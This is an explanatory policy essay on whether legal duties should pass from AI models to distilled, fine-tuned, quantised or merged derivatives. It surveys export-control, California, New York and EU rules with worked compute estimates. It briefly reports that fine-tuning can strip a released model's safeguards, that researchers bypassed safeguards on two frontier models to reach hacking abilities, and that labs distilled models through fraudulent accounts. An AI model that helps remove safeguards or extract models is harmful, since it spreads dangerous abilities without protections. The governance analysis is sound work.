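# Should obligations follow an AI model to the models distilled or fine-tuned from it?

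## What it means for a duty to follow a model

Developers make many new AI models from older ones, either by training a copy of an existing model further or by training a different model to imitate its answers. The new model is a derivative, the older one is its parent, and the chain of parents and derivatives it belongs to is its lineage. Legal duties on AI, such as testing a model or reporting serious accidents with it, usually attach to one model and the firm that trained it. Policymakers have not settled whether these duties should also apply to models that other people make from that model. US export law already answers a similar question about goods. Its foreign direct product rule puts some items made abroad under US control because US technology or equipment went into making them.

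### Weights, outputs and training compute

A language model is a program plus a very long list of numbers, its weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, and it includes the weights of fine-tuned models. During training, software has the model guess the next word in a stretch of text, compares the guess with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold what the model has learned. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each fill a 140-gigabyte file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and alter it.

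Outputs are what a model produces when it is used, such as text, code or images. Customers of a closed model see only its outputs, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so a model with one billion weights trained on that much text would need about 9 × 10^22 operations. Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because they can write it into a rule. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats more than 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones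 and imposes heavier duties.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat open-weight AI, adds that users can bypass a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

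### How people make derivatives

To fine-tune a model, someone copies its weights and continues training them on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes. If the parent's weights are θ, the new model's weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is usually small. The new model inherits all of the parent's weights in altered form, but its training need not use any of the parent's outputs. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. It can cost far less, since a billion tokens of new examples is under one ten-thousandth of the data used to train Llama 3.

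Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that "fine-tuning" may mean changing all of a model's weights, changing some layers, or training an adapter, and that the EU's AI Act gives no technical definition. Adapters are the difficult case for a lawyer. The maker freezes the parent's weights, trains a small set of extra weights to work alongside them, and can publish only the extra ones. The published file contains none of the parent's weights, but it doesn't work unless the user also loads the parent.

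Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the possible values of each weight from 65,536 to 256 and halves the file size, so the model can run on cheaper hardware, with some loss of accuracy. The weights stay close to the parent's, which preserves nearly all the evidence of descent. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to order the members of a model family, rounded every model in three families to 8 bits. Using all the available reference models, its method still correctly identified the original model in each family and the direction of all 37 parent-and-child links.

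A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages them number by number, which for models A and B gives λA + (1 − λ)B, where λ is A's share. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses lineage to predict how well models perform, gives a fine-tuned model one parent and a merged model several. Simple averaging requires parents with the same layout of weights, and people mostly merge fine-tunes of a common base because averaging weights from unrelated training runs rarely produces a working model. The merged model inherits weights from every parent in diluted form. In the merge tests for *Witness Overlap*, which used only parents from the same family, the method placed the merged model below its family's original more than 95 per cent of the time, but the experiment did not identify which models were merged.

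Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of its parent (here also called the teacher). The maker writes a large set of prompts, collects the parent's answers, and trains the student to give the same answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method that AI labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, though the post mainly accuses three Chinese labs of using it on Anthropic's model Claude through fraudulent accounts. Distillation does not require a vast amount of data, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its R1 model with about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 others.

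Distillation does not require copying any weights from teacher to student. The two models can differ in size, internal design and how they split text into tokens, and a comparison of their weights might show nothing in common. A student can also have two kinds of parent, one that supplies its starting weights and another that supplies its training data. DeepSeek, for example, trained existing models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on R1's answers.

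Public records mostly trace a model's descent through its weights. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models. Its guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, lists four relations to a base model (adapter, finetune, quantized and merge) but has none for distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on that site, likewise counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights. Under either scheme, the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 count as descendants of Qwen or Llama, but not of R1.

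Including outputs in the definition makes descent a matter of degree. People often post chatbot answers online, and developers who train on web pages pick some of them up unintentionally. If any trace of a model's outputs counted as descent, a popular model would have an enormous number of unintended descendants. A rule about distillation therefore needs some test of quantity or purpose, which is mostly unnecessary for a rule about copied weights.

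### A family of four

Take an invented family. P is a closed frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Another firm distils P into S, starting from a base model of its own, and publishes S's weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes S on a private collection of texts and uploads the result, F. A second hobbyist merges F with an unrelated model that happens to have the same layout, and gets M. (That is an unusual merge, for the reason above, but a possible one.)

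| Model | Maker | Where its weights come from | Family outputs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Frontier developer | Its own training run | None |
| S | Second firm | The firm's own base model | P's |
| F | Hobbyist | S | None |
| M | Second hobbyist | F and an unrelated model | None |

P is connected to F and M only through the answers that the second firm collected. Under a rule that counts only weights, S starts a new family, and any duties attached to P do not pass to S, F or M. If outputs count as well, P is an ancestor of all three, even though the maker of one of them may never have heard of P.

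### Which duties, and whose

Five kinds of duty might pass down such a chain, and they differ a good deal in what they would cost the hobbyist.

A duty to license transfers means getting official permission before handing over weights, or before sending them to certain buyers or countries. Lawyers are already debating what form this duty should take. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If the duty passed to F, the hobbyist would need a licence to upload it. For S, the duty would have to apply before publication, because a licensing office could not recover the copies afterwards.

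Safety testing is the most expensive duty to repeat, but the parent model's results are a poor substitute because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that developers re-test after any fine-tuning, at least by spot-checking the key safety scenarios, and mark which parts of the parent's documentation still hold. A hobbyist can afford a spot-check, but probably not the adversarial testing that the European Commission expects for models with systemic risk.

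Incident reporting means telling someone when a model causes serious harm. The Commission requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. For derivatives, Williams and colleagues consider reports to the authority, the parent's developer, or both. If M goes wrong, a report to the second firm might reveal a fault that S and F share, or it might equally concern something that came from the unrelated model.

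Disclosing a model's origin is the easiest of the five duties to meet, often taking a single line in a file. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. People also make false claims about a model's origin. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper presenting a lineage-checking tool, gives the example of Reflection-70B, which was promoted in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Volunteers then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims were unsupported.

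Finally, use restrictions forbid certain applications or certain further changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Developers already write them into licences. To pass a restriction on, the maker of F would have to impose it on whoever downloads F, and anyone who builds a model from F would have to do the same for that model.

These duties could fall on the parent's developer, the derivative's maker, the host that stores and serves the files, or the user. Williams and colleagues describe the main choice as between regulating "upstream", where the parent's developer must guard against what others may do to the model, and "downstream", where the person who modifies the model is responsible for the result. They see weaknesses in both. P's developer has money and expertise but cannot foresee every modification and has no control over S. The hobbyist knows what went into F but may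 lack the skill to test it or the information about S needed to do so.

Knowledge of a model's descent is just as uneven. The second firm knows it distilled P. P's developer may suspect it from the pattern of requests. The hobbyist knows only what S's documentation discloses, and could owe duties because of a fact the second firm has strong reason to hide. Hugging Face, as the host, can take files down, but its guide leaves it to the uploader to name a parent. A user may see only an app with a chat window.

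### Four views and where they part

There are four main views on what should happen to S, F and M.

1. Duties should pass from parent to derivative much as US export controls pass to some foreign goods, so that S, F and M fall under P's rules because P's outputs went into making S.
2. Duties should depend on who made a model and how much they changed, as in the European Commission's guidelines, under which a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.
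3. The law should punish unauthorised extraction, meaning the collection of a model's outputs for training in breach of its terms, and should put no duty on a model merely because of its descent.
4. Licences and terms of service should settle what the makers of derivatives owe, as a matter of contract.

People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as how much to burden hobbyists for the sake of safety, and partly about three questions that evidence can help answer.

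One question is how much of P's abilities and safeguards S inherits, and how much F then inherits from S. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. Anthropic has a commercial stake in that argument, but experiments can test it. If it is right, a rule that covers S because of its descent from P has a purpose even though S has none of P's weights. If S picks up little more than P's style and a few skills, regulators would do better to test S on its own, regardless of its origin.

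Descent also has to be proved. According to *modelDNA*, the record of which models were fine-tuned from which on Hugging Face depends almost entirely on developers reporting it honestly, and a false accusation is the worst error a lineage tool can make, worse than a missed detection. That ranking matters more when a legal duty depends on whether one model descends from another. The evidence available also depends on which link is disputed. An investigator can compare F's weights with S's, but the link from P to S may have left traces only in S's behaviour.

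Rules would also differ in reach, meaning how many models and people they cover. *Spanner* (2026), another paper on lineage, cites a count of 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. A duty on every derivative would bind many people who have never employed a lawyer. A compute threshold would exempt most of them, but the researchers Hacker and Holweg, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, warn that it may also miss techniques that substantially change a model's behaviour using almost no compute.

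## The case for duties that pass to derivatives, as in export law

Suppose the US government requires P's developer to get a licence before sending the weights abroad, because P can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. A foreign firm opens an account, collects 800,000 of P's answers, and trains S to imitate them. If S can then find the same flaws, the developer has lost control of the ability even though the weights never left the country. People who want duties to follow descent conclude that a control on P achieves little unless it also applies to S.

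Copying an ability this way can cost very little. DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens and the student had 70 billion weights, training would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, or a few thousand dollars of rented computing. If the original model, P, took 10^26 operations to train, it needed about 60,000 times as much computing. The base model is the expensive part, but the firm can download one for free.

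*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses the problem in the context of US controls on advanced chips. Those controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and according to CNAS, the developers and the Chinese government have been looking for ways around the controls. Distillation suits a developer short of computing power because P's developer has already paid for most of the computing.

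Supporters of descent-based duties can argue that these duties take effect earlier than a rule that controls S only if tests show it is dangerous, whatever its origin. The second firm knows on the first day that it is copying P, but nobody can test S until it exists. If the firm publishes the weights as soon as training ends, a bad test result comes too late to prevent their release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule on exports of chips and model weights, gives a similar reason for strictness, which is that after a single leak it would be hard to stop a model's weights from spreading around the world. The supporters' argument holds only if S has P's dangerous abilities.

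### How the foreign direct product rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It has power only over items "subject to" its Export Administration Regulations. These include nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything made there, wherever it is now. A foreign-made item is also subject to the regulations if it contains enough controlled US content or falls under one of several foreign direct product rules.

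The regulations define a direct product as the "immediate product" of using a technology or a piece of software. If a Taiwanese firm designs a chip with controlled US software, the chip is a direct product. A phone containing the chip is not, because nobody used the design software to make the phone. Under that definition, control stops after one generation. But the regulations also cover items made by a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself a direct product of US technology. Control therefore extends from a machine built with US technology to the chips it makes, one generation further down. It reaches each extra generation only if officials write that generation into the regulations.

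The rule also covers only certain kinds of chips made with certain kinds of technology, a limit lawyers call its product scope. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the version for advanced computing. In that version, the US technology must fall under certain numbered entries on the Commerce Control List, and the finished item must fall under others, such as the entry for high-end AI chips. The rule doesn't cover a chip for a kitchen timer, even if its designers used the same software.

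The second test, destination scope, requires that the item be going to a place or a use that the rule covers, and that the seller have "knowledge" of this. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller gains nothing by not asking. The destination scope for advanced computing used to cover a list of countries that included China, until BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025. Meeting both tests gives BIS jurisdiction, but whether the seller needs a licence depends on further rules about the country, the buyer and the use.

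Some versions turn on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US items, and for some of them a footnote beside the name extends the direct product rule as well. BIS used this in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A foreign factory that relied on certain US technology or equipment could no longer make chips for Huawei without a licence, even ordinary chips that it could freely sell to others. BIS added footnotes for Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing in 2022 and in advanced chipmaking in 2024. The equivalent for AI would be a duty that applied when a listed firm made or received S, and that left everyone else's derivatives alone. (H.R. 8283, a bill in Congress, targets unauthorised extraction more directly.)

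Under a separate content test, a foreign-made item is subject to the regulations if controlled US parts, software or technology make up more than 25 per cent of its value. For countries such as Iran and North Korea the figure is 10 per cent, and for a few sensitive items any share is enough. Export lawyers call a share below the limit de minimis. An item with less than 25 per cent US content can still be a direct product, because the direct product rule concerns how it was made rather than what it contains. S contains none of P's weights, so a content test would have to value P's outputs as a share of S, and there is no agreed method for that.

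The regulations mostly don't cover published technology and software. Under section 734.7, something is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. A foreign firm that builds on published US technology therefore takes on no obligations by doing so. If the firm publishes its own software, the regulations usually don't cover that either.

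This scheme, applied literally to the invented family, would cover less than its supporters want. S might count as the immediate product of P's outputs, if those outputs were controlled technology. But F is a product of S, and M is a product of F, so officials would have to extend the rule by two generations to cover them. Because the second firm has published S, the present exclusion would also exempt all three models. The only duty that passes along the chain is the duty to get a licence. The foreign direct product rule has never required a factory in Taiwan to repeat an American firm's safety tests or report accidents with its products.

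### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS applied the idea to AI. It added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. Firms based in the United States or 18 other places, mostly allies, were exempt if they met security conditions. BIS would refuse licences for everyone else by default.

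The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a proxy for a model's ability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already in many countries and foreign developers had similar models.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, so a developer who trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have crossed the threshold. Collecting and preparing the training data did not count. On a natural reading, the computing used to generate P's 800,000 answers was data collection, so it would not have counted towards S's total.

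BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted models made by training those weights further, as long as the extra training stayed within the larger of two limits: a flat 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model. The second limit is larger only when matching that model takes more than 8 × 10^25 operations. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens uses about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the flat limit.

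BIS also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. Suppose a foreign firm distils P into S and publishes S, which becomes the best open model in the world. Every closed model weaker than S would then drop out of the control, so a more capable S would have left BIS controlling fewer models. Defenders of descent-based duties can use this as a strong illustration of their point.

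For models trained abroad, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l). A foreign-made model came under US control if it met the description in ECCN 4E091 and came from a data centre running on chips or computers that were subject to the regulations. BIS treated the data centre as the plant and the chips as its major components. The rule applied to all destinations worldwide. Control typically passed from US technology to factory equipment, then to chips, and then to model weights. Because P was not part of this chain, the rule could cover a foreign firm that had never queried P and exclude one that had copied P thoroughly.

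Copied weights were a partial exception, because the rule did extend to models built from a controlled model's weights. BIS added a note that a controlled foreign model stayed controlled after fine-tuning, quantisation or other further training, and explained that doing the later work on uncontrolled chips would not change this.

Some variations make the pattern easier to see. Assume that each closed model below is more capable than the best open one.

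| What a foreign firm does | Would the 2025 rule have controlled the result? |
|---|---|
| Distils P into a base model, using 10^25 operations in all on controlled chips, and keeps the weights closed | No, because the total is under 10^26 |
| Trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips and never uses P | Yes |
| Trains the same model and publishes the weights | No, because published weights were exempt |
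| Fine-tunes a foreign model already under the rule, on uncontrolled chips | Yes, because of its parent |

Export law does not cover S because its maker published it, and S's size would probably exclude it as well. F and M are also excluded because they start from published weights and add very little training.

BIS also put no new limits on access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a closed model. It regarded API access as the way to share the benefits of advanced models while keeping the weights safe. The second firm used an API to collect P's answers. BIS did consider such leaks. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, approved data centres abroad had to limit how fast information could leave any interface to controlled weights, and had to secure some APIs against "model extraction attacks". Those duties applied only to whoever stored P, not to S.

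Nobody has to comply with the rule now. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to prepare for most of it, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe the rule's formal status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 blog essay, treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Trump administration promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain.

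### State laws that named derivatives

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, put duties on the developer of a "covered model", broadly one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and extended many of those duties to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned with fairly little computing, and copies combined with other software. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

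Below that level, the duties would have stayed with the original developer. Before releasing P, its developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither P nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, and that investigators could trace harm to the model that caused it. A hobbyist who fine-tuned P would have had no duties under these provisions, but P's developer would have had to plan for what the hobbyist might do.

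California's list of derivatives includes only copies of the covered model, so S would not have been a derivative of P, however closely it imitated P. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Distillation, which the bill would not have covered, is one way to make such a model.

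The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, explicitly included distilled models in its definition of a frontier model. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if it was made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of that size and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

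That definition is narrower than it looks. It requires the student to be smaller than the teacher, so it would not cover a firm that distilled P into a model of the same size. It also requires supervised learning, which means training on worked examples. A firm that had P score its student's attempts, and rewarded the student for high scores, could argue that this was reinforcement learning and did not count. Someone would also have to decide when two models have similar capabilities, and which tests to use.

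The clause covered only one generation of distilled models. A model distilled from S would not have qualified, because the teacher had to be in the $100 million class and S qualified only by being distilled from such a model. F would not have qualified either, because its maker fine-tuned S and did not use distillation.

The $5 million threshold limited the clause even more. It applied to the cost of computing in a model's "final training run", a term the act did not define. If the term covers only the run on P's answers, a distillation on the scale described above would cost about a thousandth of the threshold. If it also covers the training of S's base model, S might well exceed the threshold. The choice between these readings would have decided whether the clause applied to ordinary distilled models or only to a few giant projects.

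Even a model that qualified did not always create duties, because the act bound only "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A second firm that spent $6 million distilling S, and had no other frontier models, would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause therefore mattered mainly for big companies, including those distilling their own large models into smaller ones for sale.

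The act applied the whole set of duties to those companies, which is much more than export law does. The developer of a qualifying distilled model had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, put safeguards in place, hold back a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation. The act also regulated potential parent models by requiring a large developer's protocol to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

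In March 2026 an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one that defines frontier models by compute. That definition has no distillation clause in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, presented the revised law as building on California's framework. California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to the vetoed bill, has no such clause either. The wish to match California may be the whole explanation, though it explains the overall rewrite better than the loss of this clause, which New York could have added to California's wording.

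### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used export powers directly on two AI models. He sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. This one was far broader. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States.

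According to Mayer Brown, the letter followed warnings that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls, writing in a post that "A license is no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

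Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 by name. The wording that Bloomberg published doesn't mention models distilled or fine-tuned from them, and Harvard Law Review reads the requirement as attached to the two named models themselves. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, so the two names covered largely one set of abilities. A foreign firm that had already distilled Fable 5 into its own model could have kept selling that model while Anthropic's customers had access to neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5.

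The action did affect future derivatives, because nobody could collect new outputs from either model while both were off. Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to defend the letter on related grounds, arguing that a foreign customer who can distil a model has in effect received it. On that theory, the possibility of making S would justify controlling P, but S itself would remain uncontrolled once made.

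In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried the department. If they did, the licence requirement had taken Anthropic's models away from its customers while leaving the capability in circulation.

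No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, but Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

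### The objection from overreach abroad

Suppose the second firm is French, trains S in France and sells it only there. Its one link with the United States is a subscription to P. Many people outside the United States would find it strange if the firm needed the US government's permission to sell S to a customer in Lyon, and their governments might agree. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment they made under American licences. The British and French governments told their companies to carry on, and the administration lifted the restrictions that November.

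The rule works better for chips than for models because foreign factories need American tools, spare parts and software every month, and BIS can cut off their supply. The second firm needs nothing more from P once it has P's answers. BIS could still hurt a large firm by restricting its supply of chips, which is roughly how the 2025 rule would have worked. It has no such leverage over the hobbyist who made F, who may own a single graphics card and has no plans to buy another.

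Supporters can reply that the United States need not act alone or treat every country alike. The 2025 rule was less strict with firms from allied countries, and an agreement among the countries where most frontier developers work would remove much of the diplomatic objection. It would not help much in the case CNAS worries about, a firm in China, whose government has no reason to join.

These duties could also drive customers away. If training on P's outputs brings American jurisdiction with it, a careful foreign company will build on another developer's model, perhaps a Chinese one with open weights. Factories can rarely switch suppliers so easily. It is hard to guess how much business American developers would lose, and the amount would depend on how far ahead their models were.

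### Whether a model's answers are controlled technology

The foreign direct product rule applies to foreign-made products of controlled technology. To treat S as a direct product of P, the government would have to show that P's answers, which its developer sells to the public, are technology in the legal sense. Existing law provides little support for that claim.

Under the regulations, technology means information required for the development, production or use of an item, so an answer about French irregular verbs does not qualify. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were supposedly required. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS has long understood a "release" of technology to mean handing over something like source code, and that in 2016 it said merely potential access does not count. A customer of P never sees its weights, design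 or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the letter stretches the law from transfers of technology to mere use.

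Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model from its answers to reconstructing a program's source code, the version people write and read, from its object code, the version machines run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. Giving the same person the object code does not, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one. The comparison is a fair reading of the regulations, but it is weaker as policy because reconstructing source code is slow and expensive, while distilling a model may cost a few thousand dollars.

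Some individual answers might count as controlled technology, a possibility Rozenshtein raised, according to Harvard Law Review. According to an article in Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate technical information that export laws restrict, but those laws suit single transfers between known parties and fit badly with a system that continually writes new answers for strangers. Controlling individual answers would also do little about S, because a distillation set made of mathematics, code and general questions might contain no restricted answer and still teach the student a great deal.

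A better argument would treat P's answers as a single collection. Under export law, the technology "required" for a listed item is the part peculiarly responsible for the item reaching the controlled level of performance. If S performs at a level that only P's answers made possible, the collection is arguably "required" technology. But this argument works only if models like S are on a control list. ECCN 4E091 was the only entry for model weights, BIS does not enforce it, and it excluded published models anyway.

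Congress could change the law. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the Remote Access Security Act was already pending, and it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The bill would settle whether the government can stop a foreign firm from using P, but it wouldn't change S's status. To reach S, Congress would have to define a distilled model, decide how many generations to include, and say whether publishing the weights still exempts a model from control. New York's short-lived clause offers a draft of that definition and shows most of its difficulties.

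## The case for duties based on the developer and the size of the change

Many lawmakers would rather base duties on who trained a model and how much computing they used than define distilled models or trace a model's descent. They put duties on the few firms that use very large amounts of computing. Someone who builds on such a firm's model owes duties only for what they add.

One argument for these duties is that developers have different resources. P's developer can afford to test whether a model would help with an attack on a power grid, and to delay the release if it would. If the law required the hobbyist who made F to repeat those tests, he would do them badly or give up, and so would thousands of others whose models differ from their parents mainly in tone or subject. He can, however, say exactly which texts went into F, and a duty limited to what was added would require people to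 provide only information they already have.

Compute is also easier to check than ancestry. For a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with ability and fairly easy to measure and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET adds that a threshold set at the level of the largest training runs, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, automatically spares smaller developers. Large runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which regulators can track, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out. A compute rule can therefore take effect before a model exists, an advantage that supporters of descent-based duties claim for their own approach. The EU already expects developers to estimate their compute before a large run begins.

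### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", broadly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market. Legislators foresaw that others would modify these models but did not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

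Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on ordinary product rules, under which an overhauled product may count as new if the overhaul was meant to change its performance, purpose or type. Few people can predict whether a change to a language model will be significant in this sense, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion", under which it expects a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

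If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an original with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Both are based on the bottom of the compute range for their class, so a modifier who doesn't know the real number usually faces a stricter test than one who does. If P took 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24 for a modifier who didn't know that and 3.3 × 10^25 for one who did.

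A modifier who crosses the threshold has narrower duties than the original provider. The technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content have to cover only the new data. The duties for models with systemic risk are not narrowed in this way. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, like any other provider of such a model.

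The points above concern changes made by outsiders. When a provider develops its own model further, the European Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as the same model. It does so because firms distil, quantise and merge their own models so often that nobody can say clearly where one model ends and the next begins. Duties in the EU therefore follow a model to its descendants, but only within one firm. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be unclear which of them made the modification, and the Commission thinks the answer may depend on who controls the weights.

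### Counting the compute behind a distilled model

An example shows how far ordinary derivatives fall below the line. The base model in this example has 32 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the same amount of text as one of the models in the Commission's annex. If training uses every weight for every token, the rule of six operations per weight per token applies, and the base model took 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is about 1.15 × 10^24.

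Now someone trains it on 800,000 of P's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. One pass over these 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations.

| Change to the base model | New tokens processed | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's fine-tune | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1/6,000 |
| One pass over P's answers | 4 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1/1,500 |
| Ten passes over P's answers | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1/150 |
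| Further training on a huge new collection of text | 6 trillion | 1.15 × 10^24 | All of it |

The number of weights cancels out of the last column, so when someone retrains all of a model's weights, the one-third test checks whether they used a third as much text as the original developer did. Nobody distils on that scale by accident. Even if the maker did not know the base model's compute and had to use the fixed figure of 3.3 × 10^22, one pass over P's answers would use about a fortieth of that.

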